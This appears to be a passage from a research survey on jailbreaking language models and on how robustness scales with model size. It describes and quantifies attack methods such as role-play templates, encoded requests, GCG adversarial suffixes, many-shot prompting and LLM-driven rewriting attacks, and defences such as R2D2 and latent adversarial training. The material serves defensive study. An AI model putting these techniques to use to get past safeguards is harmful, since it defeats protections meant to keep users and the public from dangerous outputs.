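Within months, the team became more critical of its own work. That September, dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, said the project had fallen "well short" of its target and the original announcement had been too positive. One researcher had needed about 40 minutes with the tool to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, low enough to let it through.

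dmz suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. The team had asked contractors to push the score as low as possible, which encouraged borderline injuries rather than blatant ones. It had also updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool, so contractors could keep reusing a trick that worked. Because better choices might have produced a better result, the team didn't regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails. It still considered the method one of the most promising, but no longer expected robustness to come easily.

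Doubling the attacker's time is a gain, but a small one compared with the original goal. Keeping an attacker busy for a 40-hour week would take between six and seven more doublings from 26 minutes. The experiment doesn't show what those doublings would require.

### Two reasons to doubt that scale would be enough

The models available in 2023 had gone through far more safety training than Redwood's classifier. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming, the kind the companies had trained their models to refuse.

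| Share of the 32 requests that succeeded | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Popular role-play template | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Request and answer in an encoding | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The attacks also worked on requests the researchers hadn't seen while designing them. At least one of the three best attacks succeeded on 96% of 317 new requests against GPT-4 and on 99% against Claude.

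There is evidence that Anthropic trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. The role-play template in the table never worked on it, and it refused even a harmless request placed inside these templates. But an attacker who switched to another method could still get an answer to every request.

The researchers built many of their attacks around the two failure modes they had proposed, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. To test whether competing objectives explained an attack's success, they changed the part of the attack that was supposed to create the conflict. One attack told the model to begin its answer with words that a refusal was unlikely to follow. It worked on 22% of requests to GPT-4, but on only 6% when they replaced the opening with a plain greeting. Another attack told the model not to use the usual wording of refusals, and it worked on 25% of requests but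 on none when they reversed its rules.

Encoded requests were their main example of mismatched generalisation. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't read them, and 91% of its responses were neither a refusal nor a relevant answer. GPT-4 could read them and complied with about a third, so its greater capability had made it more vulnerable to these requests. The researchers expected this to continue as models learned more formats, because each new ability would give attackers something else to combine.

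Their argument about competing objectives starts from how developers train models. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose method GPT-4 built on, learned by maximising an objective of roughly this form:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(z)]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for response $y$ to request $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage. The KL term measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$, and the last term is higher when the model still predicts ordinary text $z$ well. The reward can favour refusal, but the other two terms pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour, even when the model has more parameters.

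A simplified case shows how an attacker can exploit it. If $\gamma$ is zero and training finds the best possible solution, then for one complying response and one refusal,

$$\frac{\pi(\text{comply})}{\pi(\text{refuse})}=\frac{\pi_0(\text{comply})}{\pi_0(\text{refuse})}\,e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the extra reward for refusing. Suppose $\Delta/\beta$ is 10. Training then divides the odds of compliance by about 22,000, which is plenty for a plain request. But if an attack makes the earlier model favour compliance by 100,000 to 1, the trained model still favours it by about 4.5 to 1.

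The conflict between objectives exists at every size, but its outcome can change with size, so the formula doesn't imply that the attacker must succeed. A larger reward model might recognise more of the disguised requests and give a bigger reward for refusing them, which would increase $\Delta$. The formula also assumes that training has taught the model the right response to the attacked request. For requests unlike any in the training data, whether the model refuses depends on how well refusals generalise.

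Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt couldn't inspect the commercial models' weights or training data, so their evidence for these explanations was indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two failure modes a prominent hypothesis and says the causes of jailbreaks are still not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks combining several techniques provide evidence for mismatched generalisation.

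### Automated attacks that transferred

In early 2023, people still devised most jailbreaks by hand. Automated search had worked well against image classifiers but had mostly failed against chat models. Zou, Wang and colleagues made automated search reliable against chat models with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which they introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023).

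GCG looks for a suffix $s$ that, when added to a harmful request $x$, minimises

$$-\log p(t \mid x,s)$$

where $t$ is an opening that agrees to the request. Once a model has begun by agreeing, it usually goes on to answer. Each step replaces one token of the suffix, keeping whichever of the tested candidates gives the lowest loss. By minimising the total loss over 25 requests and several open models with at most 13 billion parameters, Zou and colleagues found suffixes that worked on requests and models outside the search.

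They then tried the suffixes on commercial models whose weights they didn't have. A request counted as broken if any of four suffixes worked.

| Share of 388 requests that succeeded | No suffix | At least one suffix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 66.0% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |

The paper's overview gives a higher figure for GPT-4, 53.6%. The attack also had more chances to succeed against PaLM 2, because the researchers took eight responses to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied.

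These results made jailbreaking less work, because an attacker could run one search on small open models and reuse the resulting suffix on many requests to much larger ones. When one researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, the success rate rose to nearly 100%.

The newer models did look more robust, as the modest expectation predicted. Zou and colleagues noted this but thought the numbers might be misleading. Vicuna, the main open model used in the search, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. It was therefore more similar to GPT-3.5 than to Claude, and attacks tend to transfer better between similar models. Claude's chat interface also seemed to have a separate content filter. In some cases the researchers got past Claude 2 by starting with a word game that substituted other words for key terms. The 2.1% transfer rate shows that these particular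 suffixes worked badly on Claude 2, but not how it would have performed against an attack optimised for it.

Zou and colleagues saw an unwelcome parallel with image classifiers, where developers almost never used the best defences because of their limitations and the resources they required. The obvious next step was to train chat models repeatedly on GCG attacks, but the researchers left open whether this would make models robust without making them less useful.

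### Do safeguards have to be as capable as the model?

*Jailbroken* concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle it called "safety-capability parity." For instance, a filter that can't decode a message will miss a harmful request that the model can read.

This argument is convincing for a filter that passes whatever it can't understand. A filter could instead block messages it can't understand, much as Redwood's classifier rejected many harmless passages to avoid missing injuries. That did little harm in a story generator, which could try again, but a chatbot that turned away a quarter of harmless requests would be close to useless. Even a very cautious filter can fail if the attacker uses ordinary-looking language whose meaning it misses. A weaker safeguard can therefore protect a stronger model to some extent, but only by refusing more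 harmless requests.

Parity between safeguards and capabilities also gives scale a role in defence, because developers can use a model's abilities to build its safeguards. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt expected that protecting future models would require models of similar sophistication. They objected to relying on scale alone, writing that larger models and more data would not guarantee that refusals generalise as broadly as capabilities. That leaves open the possibility that the gap narrows.

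Some of the researchers' own results are consistent with the gap narrowing. The role-play template succeeded less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 also refused 66% of the encoded requests, even though the researchers thought its safety training probably contained nothing like them. Its refusals had carried over to an unfamiliar format, but not reliably.

Comparing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 can't show whether larger models generalise their refusals better, because the two differed in safety training as well as size. A fair test would compare models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, using an attack that is equally strong against each.

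## Whether larger models are harder to jailbreak

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested 18 attack methods on 33 models using HarmBench, a collection of 510 harmful requests with a standard procedure for attacking models and judging their answers. To study the effect of size, they compared the success rates of four attacks on six model families, at sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within model families. GCG, for example, succeeded on 31.8% of requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 30.2% of requests to the 13-billion-parameter version. Differences between families were much larger. They concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size, although Ganguli and colleagues' results had suggested otherwise.

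Their judge counted an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to comply, even if the malware it wrote, for example, didn't run. This separates a model's willingness from its competence. The one exception was requests to reproduce copyrighted text, for which the judge required the actual text. On those requests, attacks succeeded more often against the largest models, probably because the smaller ones couldn't recite the text.

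The comparison included only a few sizes in each family, so it could have missed a modest effect of size, but it makes a large effect unlikely, at least for those models and attacks.

### An attack that works better on larger models

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) studied an attack that had only just become practical, because the longest context windows (the amount of text a model can read at once) grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023. The attacker writes a long fake dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then asks the real question at the end. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently for several kinds of harmful request.

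The attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. For $n$ examples, the results fitted a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n)\big]=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K$$

The left side falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely. $C$ sets how unlikely that answer is at the start, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the left side falls as examples are added, and $K$ is the level it never falls below, however many examples are added. Performance on harmless tasks followed the same kind of law, which suggests that the attack works by the same mechanism as ordinary learning from examples.

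Anil and colleagues then attacked five sizes of model from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning. The attack tended to need fewer examples on larger models, and $\alpha$ was larger for them on many tasks. Safety training made harmful answers less likely at the start, which corresponds to a higher $C$, but it didn't reduce $\alpha$.

A larger $\alpha$ also makes a higher $C$ less useful. If $K$ is zero, bringing the left side down to a level $\ell$ takes

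$$n=\left(\frac{C}{\ell}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

examples. Suppose safety training doubles $C$. An attacker then needs four times as many examples if $\alpha$ is 0.5, but only twice as many if $\alpha$ is 1. The same improvement in $C$ therefore delays the attacker less on a model that learns faster from its prompt.

Later results are mixed. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. *PANDAS* (2025) tested newer models of about that size and found that adding examples did not consistently make attacks more successful. To explain this, it suggested that models this small may make poorer use of long inputs, and that some developers had trained their models against long attacks. According to *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), a defence called SafeEnd substantially reduces attack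 success on both open-weight and commercial models with little loss of speed or usefulness. Anil and colleagues' trend is good evidence that capability can create a weakness, but developers can evidently reduce it.

### When a low success rate means confusion

Small models show the same effect with other attacks. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 attacks on 59 models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, was +0.11 between model size and average attack success. A correlation that small could easily be chance.

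For two of the attacks, larger models were clearly more vulnerable. The correlation between size and vulnerability was +0.44 for AutoDAN, which repeatedly mutates disguises written by people, and +0.50 for SimpleAdaptive, which combines an elaborate template with an optimised suffix. AutoDAN succeeded on 34% of requests to a SmolLM2 model with 360 million parameters and 61% of requests to one with 1.7 billion. Wang and colleagues attributed this to larger models' ability to understand complicated prompts, much as GPT-4 could read encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't.

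Some of the smallest models seemed to resist complicated attacks because they lost track of the request. MobiLlama, with half a billion parameters, complied with 53% of plain harmful requests, but with only 1.4% when the attacker led up to the request over several turns. Another model rated how relevant the answers were, and the model families that seemed most resistant to complex attacks scored lowest.

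It helps to split a successful attack into three parts:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{understands})\times P(\text{complies}\mid\text{understands})\times P(\text{answer counts}\mid\text{complies})$$

More capable models tend to understand more disguised requests and give better answers, while better refusals make them comply less often. For example, a small model might understand half of the disguised requests, comply with 80% of those, and give a good enough answer 70% of the time when it complies. The attack would then succeed on 28% of requests. A larger model might understand 95%, comply with only 50% of those, and give a good enough answer 95% of the time. The attack would succeed on 45% of requests, even though the larger model refuses much more often.

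In the StableLM family, too, the larger model was safer when asked a harmful question directly but easier to jailbreak with AutoDAN. Two versions with 1.6 billion parameters complied with 76% and 61% of plain requests, while a version with 12 billion complied with 19%. AutoDAN succeeded on 66% and 74% of requests to the small versions and on 86% to the large one.

### Suffix attacks on the DeepSeek models

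*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used HarmBench to test five models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that suffix attacks also worked better on larger models.

| Parameters | Plain request | Suffix attack (GCG) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 34.4% | 33.4% |
| 7 billion | 40.9% | 43.1% |
| 8 billion | 41.6% | 44.7% |
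| 14 billion | 41.6% | 35.9% |
| 32 billion | 40.0% | 55.3% |

Adding the suffix did not raise the attack's success rate over asking plainly on the smallest model, but it raised the rate by 15 percentage points on the largest. Wu and colleagues suggested that adding parameters may make refusals less consistent.

The evidence for a trend is weaker than comparing the first and last rows suggests. Attack success fell at 14 billion parameters, and much of the overall rise comes from the 32-billion model. DeepSeek made all five models by distillation, which here means training smaller existing models on a larger model's answers. It used Qwen models for four of them and a Llama model for the 8-billion one, so they differed in more than size. They also complied with about 40% of plain requests, which left the attack relatively few refusals to overcome. The published tables may contain a copying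 error, because the results for two different attacks are identical to two decimal places at all five sizes.

Wu and colleagues also tested OpenAI's models. GPT-4 Turbo complied with 9.7% of plain requests, compared with 22% and 34% for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the requests were replaced with prompts developed elsewhere using the rewriting attack TAP, the rates were 58% for GPT-4 Turbo and 63% and 48% for the older models. GPT-4 Turbo was therefore much better at refusing plain requests but not clearly better at resisting rewritten ones. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of these models, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to size.

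### How much of the extra compute is resistance

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They chose this family because the safety training method was the same at each size. They measured the compute an attacker needed to succeed on half of the requests, in trillions of floating-point operations (TFLOPs), and the success rate after ten steps.

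| | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix attack: TFLOPs for 50% success | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
| Rewriting attack: TFLOPs for 50% success | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Template attack: TFLOPs for 50% success | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |
| Suffix attack: success after ten steps | 99% | 81% | 73% |
| Rewriting attack: success after ten steps | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Template attack: success after ten steps | 99% | 98% | 94% |

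The compute needed rose 20-fold for suffix attacks and 2.8-fold for templates from the smallest model to the largest. A second set of requests, which partly overlapped with the first, gave ratios of 19.8 and 2.7.

Most of the 20-fold increase comes from the extra compute each step takes on a larger model. Ehghaghi and colleagues counted a suffix step as 131 runs of the model, 128 for the candidate suffixes and three for the gradient calculation. At 100 tokens, those runs take about 13 TFLOPs on the smallest model and 183 on the largest, a factor of 14. The reported totals therefore correspond to averages of about 1.5 and 2.2 steps, so the attacker needed only about 1.4 times as many steps on the largest model.

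This estimate is rough because the reported totals aren't quite consistent with the formulas. The formulas include the compute used by a judge with eight billion parameters, which reads about 2,000 tokens after every step. One such reading would take about 30 TFLOPs, more than the 8.2 reported in total for templates on the smallest model, so the totals seem to omit much of the judge's compute. If they include some of it, the smallest model took fewer steps than estimated, and the factor of 1.4 is too low.

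The compute needed for each step matters to an attacker who runs the model on their own hardware. But the 50% threshold is a poor measure of resistance to a well-optimised suffix. Each step changes only one token of a 20-token suffix, so half of the requests succeeded while the suffix was still close to its starting point.

Success after ten steps is a better measure, and by that measure the larger models resisted suffix attacks better. But ten steps is a short search. Each run took at most about ten hours on one GPU for 200 requests, or three minutes per request, whereas Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes to build a single GCG attack on a 7-billion-parameter model. A longer search might have closed much of the gap. An attacker also has little reason to use suffixes on the 7-billion model when templates succeed on 94% of requests for a fraction of the compute.

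### Why suffix results disagree

Attack success fell with model size in the Qwen2.5 experiment and rose in the DeepSeek one. Howe and colleagues also found that it fell in Qwen2.5, using their own version of the attack. The two model families probably differ, since the DeepSeek models refused so little to begin with.

How robustness is measured can also change the trend found for the same models. Ehghaghi and colleagues reported that GCG's success rate on Qwen2.5 fell from 99% at half a billion parameters to 81% at three billion. When Wang and colleagues ran GCG on the same two sizes, its success rate barely changed, from 56% to 54%.

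The two teams used different requests, judges and rules for counting. Ehghaghi and colleagues used a general-purpose chat model to judge up to ten responses, stopping at the first one it judged unsafe. Wang and colleagues used the classifier that HarmBench's developers had trained for the task, and turned off randomness in the target model's answers. In their test, the smallest Qwen2.5 model complied with only 13% of plain requests, which is hard to reconcile with a model that complies with half of them after a step or two.

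A lenient judge could by itself make attack success appear to fall as model size increases. It would count the smallest model's muddled, useless answers as successful jailbreaks, so larger models would seem safer because they either refused outright or answered properly. A strict judge would reject those muddled answers, making larger models look more vulnerable. Neither team published a human review of sampled responses at each model size, which would settle the question.

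### Different training at the same size

Ehghaghi and colleagues also held size fixed and varied the training, using four versions of Tulu 3 with eight billion parameters each. Tulu 3 is an openly documented family of models whose developers released a version after each training stage. The first version has only been pretrained. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and a final stage of reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

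| Success after ten steps | Suffix | Rewriting | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After preference optimisation | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The model was most robust after supervised fine-tuning, and the later training stages undid much of the gain. The success rate of template jailbreaks rose from 50% to 90% with no change in model size. By comparison, a 14-fold increase in the size of Qwen2.5 had lowered the rate only from 99% to 94%.

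Ehghaghi and colleagues suggested that the preference data contained few attacks and that rewards for correct answers did little to preserve careful refusals, but they didn't test either explanation. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in MiniCPM, a two-billion-parameter model, where average attack success was 42% after supervised fine-tuning and 61% for a version that had also gone through preference optimisation.

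Safety training can make a model more resistant to some jailbreaks and less resistant to others. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of a 4-billion-parameter model with extra reinforcement learning against harmful requests in ordinary language. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that this training cut the success rate of rewriting attacks from 98% to 75% but raised that of suffix attacks from 36% to 67%. The success rate of template attacks barely changed.

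### Better models also make better attackers

All of these comparisons changed the target while keeping the attacker's ability roughly fixed. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, varied both. They used language models to attack other language models in more than 600 pairings, with 29 targets and four attacks that imitate human methods, such as rewriting, persuasion and gradual conversation. Ordinary chat models tend to refuse to help with such attacks, so the researchers first trained 22 open-weight models on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals.

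The measure of capability was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. Attacks succeeded less often against targets with higher scores, except for four early Llama models that were much more robust than their scores predicted.

Panfilov and colleagues combined the two effects into one relation. Let $a$ and $t$ be the attacker's and target's scores as fractions, and let $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The capability gap and the predicted success rate $s$ are

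$$\delta=\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(s)=1.73\,\delta-0.79$$

The two constants come from the median fit across targets, excluding the four unusual Llama models. Success here means that at least one of up to 25 attempts with the best of the four attacks worked.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 40% | 68% |
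| 62% | 62% | 31% |
| 62% | 85% | 5% |
| 85% | 85% | 31% |

In the third row, an attacker that could break two thirds of requests to a weak model breaks almost none to a strong one, which fits the expectation that larger models would be harder to jailbreak. But the last row gives the same 31% as the second, because targets gain nothing if attackers improve as fast as they do. A model already in use is in a worse position, since its own score stays the same while new open-weight models give attackers better tools.

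Panfilov and colleagues also applied the relation to people, treating a human as an attacker with a score of 89.8%. They predicted that manual jailbreaking would fade as models passed that score. Against a target scoring 95%, the formula gives a human attacker a success rate of about 11%. Panfilov and colleagues noted that a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues went further and described AI systems that nobody could jailbreak, but offered no empirical evidence.

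The forecast for human attackers is the weakest part of the work. A multiple-choice score is a doubtful measure of how well someone attacks a chatbot. People also reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests, which the automated attackers didn't do. A new attack can also shift the whole curve. In these experiments, the rewriting attack TAP kept working across larger capability gaps than the other attacks did.

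The evidence for this relation is weaker for targets than for attackers. The researchers fitted a separate line for each target, so within each fit only the attacker changed. That is good evidence that stronger attackers do better, because the target's safety training stayed the same. The claim that stronger targets resist better rests on comparisons between targets that differed in much more than capability. However, a curve fitted to Qwen2.5 targets predicted attack success against leading commercial models reasonably well, which supports the relation.

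### What else changes along with size

In 2026, Canale sorted the published results on model size and jailbreaks. Larger models were easier to jailbreak in some, harder in others, and the rest showed no clear trend. Part of the disagreement comes from the attacks, because many-shot prompts and adversarial suffixes exploit different abilities. The rest is hard to interpret because models of different sizes almost always differ in other ways too.

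Safety training is the most obvious confound, as with the early Llama models that broke Panfilov and colleagues' trend. Llama 2 was known for refusing harmless requests, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 appears to have gone through adversarial training. Later Llama models returned to the trend even though they were more capable. Panfilov and colleagues would have liked to measure defence by the compute used for safety training, but developers rarely disclose it.

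Models also differ in how much text they were pretrained on. Wang and colleagues found that small models trained on more text resisted plain requests better, with a correlation of −0.49 between the amount of text and attack success. For the more elaborate SimpleAdaptive attack, the correlation was +0.15, so extra text didn't help. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini models were somewhat more robust on average than a Llama 3.2 model of similar size, though they were trained on about a third as much text. The two developers also used different text and safety training, so this comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

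Comparing models from different developers mixes the effect of size with other differences between the developers, such as how much they spend on safety. If the companies that can afford the most capable models also spend the most on safety, more capable models will look more robust across the industry even if size has no effect and there is no trend within each family. That would reconcile Panfilov and colleagues' results for targets with HarmBench's. The two projects also tested different generations of models over a different range of capability, which could also explain why their results differ.

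To compare model sizes fairly, researchers could give every model the same safety training, but that can mean either the same number of examples or the same amount of compute. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on as many safety examples as a half-billion-parameter one takes about 14 times the compute. With equal compute, the larger model would see only about a fourteenth as many examples. The larger model could therefore be harder to jailbreak when both see the same number of examples, but easier when both get the same compute.

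## Adversarial training of chat models and the attacks that followed

Among the open models that researchers compared in 2024, how a model was trained affected its robustness much more than its size did. Adversarial training was therefore the obvious remedy to try next, and image researchers had already developed the method. It was difficult to apply to language models because each training step includes an attack, which takes far more computation for text than for images.

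### Why the image recipe was too expensive for text

A ten-step attack on an image takes about 20 passes through the network, because each step needs one forward pass to compute the output and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

GCG needs far more passes because it runs the model on every candidate suffix before each step. With Zou and colleagues' settings, it tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or about 257,000 passes for a single suffix. At 20 minutes per suffix on one GPU, attacking 32 requests this way would add almost 11 hours to every training step.

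Collecting attacks once and training on that fixed set takes less compute. Mazeika and colleagues report that researchers tried this in 2023, with negative results. Because the attacks don't change as the model learns, it may learn to refuse those prompts and little else.

### R2D2: improving old attacks instead of starting again

Mazeika and colleagues released their method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), with HarmBench in 2024. It maintains a pool of 180 attacked requests. In each training step, the program draws eight of them, improves the attack on each with five GCG steps against the current model, and updates the model's weights. The improved attacks return to the pool, so each one develops over many training steps. Every 50 steps, the program resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

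The model learns by minimising

$$-\log\big(1-p(t\mid x)\big)-\log p(r\mid x)-\log p(a\mid u)$$

where $x$ is an attacked request, $t$ is the compliant opening that the attack tries to produce, and $r$ is a fixed refusal. The term with $t$ pushes the model away from complying, and the term with $r$ pushes it towards refusing. The last term rewards a helpful answer $a$ to an ordinary request $u$, to guard against over-refusal.

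Five GCG steps take about 2,570 passes per request, a hundredth as many as a full search but about 130 times as many as an image attack. Training one 7-billion-parameter model for 500 steps took 16 hours on eight A100s, the standard data-centre GPU of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a model from the same base whose developers hadn't trained it to avoid harmful answers.

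| Attack success | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, the attack used in training | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Role-play templates written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| PAIR, a rewriting attack | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP, a rewriting attack | 66.5% | 60.8% |

Some of the robustness carried over to attacks that R2D2 had never trained on, such as templates and AutoDAN. Very little carried over to rewriting attacks, which produce fluent text unlike a GCG suffix. The highest success rate of any single attack fell only from 75% to 61%. Mazeika and colleagues suggested that developers may need to train on several kinds of attack.

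They also reported only a small loss of usefulness, but their comparison turned out to understate it. R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation marked out of ten, against 6.5 for a standard chat version of the same base model.

### Attacking the embeddings instead of the words

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. These numbers can change gradually even though tokens can't. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used this to bring back the cheap image recipe. Their attack adds a change $\delta$ to the embeddings of a harmful request and repeats the step

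$$\delta \leftarrow \delta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\log p(t\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

ten times, which makes the compliant opening $t$ more likely. The size of $\delta$ has a limit, mostly 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding. The altered embeddings usually match no real token, so nobody could type the attack into a chatbot. The researchers wanted to find out whether a model that resists these artificial attacks also resists real ones.

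They tried two versions. CAT uses much the same three-part loss as R2D2, with cut-offs that stop the model from gaining much by pushing the first two parts further. In preliminary tests without these limits, models tended to stop answering harmless requests. CAPO needs no harmless training data and minimises

$$\left(\log\frac{p(r\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(r\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(t\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(t\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

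where $p_0$ is the original model, which sees the request without the attack. With $\beta=0.25$, the loss is lowest when the odds of refusing over complying under attack are $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the original model's odds on the plain request. Pushing the odds higher raises the loss again, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

Xhonneux and colleagues counted the forward and backward passes in each method.

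| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to attack one example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Passes per training step | 82,816 | 300 | 1,536 |
| Training steps | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Total passes | 165.6 million | 234,000 | 552,960 |

They concluded that their methods need at least 299 times less compute than R2D2. That ratio is for CAPO, and the same count gives about 708 for CAT. Both ratios are probably too high, because they assumed that R2D2 attacks 32 requests in each of 2,000 steps. Mazeika and colleagues reported eight requests in each of 500 steps. With those figures, R2D2 needs about 10.5 million passes, which is 19 times CAPO's total and 45 times CAT's, so both methods still use far less compute.

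All the attacks used to test the models were ordinary text. Each success rate in the next table comes from 40 HarmBench requests. "Answered" is the share of 40 harmless requests that the model didn't refuse.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion) | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.1 |
| with CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% | 7.4 |
| with CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.5 |
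| Gemma (2 billion) | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% | 5.8 |
| with CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% | 4.6 |
| with CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 6.7 |
| with CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% | 5.8 |
| Zephyr 7B | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% | 7.3 |
| with CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% | 5.5 |
| with R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% | 5.7 |

Robustness to altered embeddings carried over to text, and the attacks used in training were the reason. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma with the CAPO loss but no attacks, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 62.5 points when they used a single attack step per example.

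The gains were uneven. CAT did not make Phi-3 more resistant to PAIR, and it helped Mistral only a little. The perfect scores for Phi-3 with CAPO are encouraging but come from a small sample. A model that fails on 7% of requests would still get through 40 of them without a failure about one time in 20. Every trained model also lost between 0.6 and 1.8 points on MT-Bench. R2D2's loss looks bigger here than in Mazeika and colleagues' work because it is measured against Zephyr instead of the weaker chat model they used.

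R2D2 also refused more than half of the harmless requests. These were phrased as commands, like the harmful requests in HarmBench, and R2D2 had partly learned to refuse commands. For example, it would refuse to tell a story when ordered to but agree when asked politely. Common benchmarks had not revealed this because they are run without chat formatting. With that formatting, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions, the continuously trained Zephyr refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none.

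### Attacking and rewriting the model's internal activations

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea deeper in the model, to its activations, which are the numbers each layer produces as it processes text. Later layers tend to represent more abstract features than the wording of the prompt, so training against changes to these activations might protect against many differently worded attacks at once.

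In the version that Casper and colleagues introduced earlier in 2024, the attack just makes the desired answer less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aimed it at a specific harmful answer $t$ instead. If $f$ stands for the layers before the attack and $g$ for those after it, the attack looks for

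$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,t\big)$$

and the developer then updates the weights to lower $L(g(f(x)+\delta^{*}),r)$, where $r$ is a refusal. In practice, the researchers attacked four layers at once, spaced through the network, and altered only the activations for the user's prompt. The targeted attack gave about the same protection as the untargeted one against some jailbreaks and much better protection against others.

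They applied the method to Llama 3 8B together with attacks on the embeddings, and compared it with refusal training that used no attacks.

| Attack success on Llama 3 8B | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
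| Many-shot prompt with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

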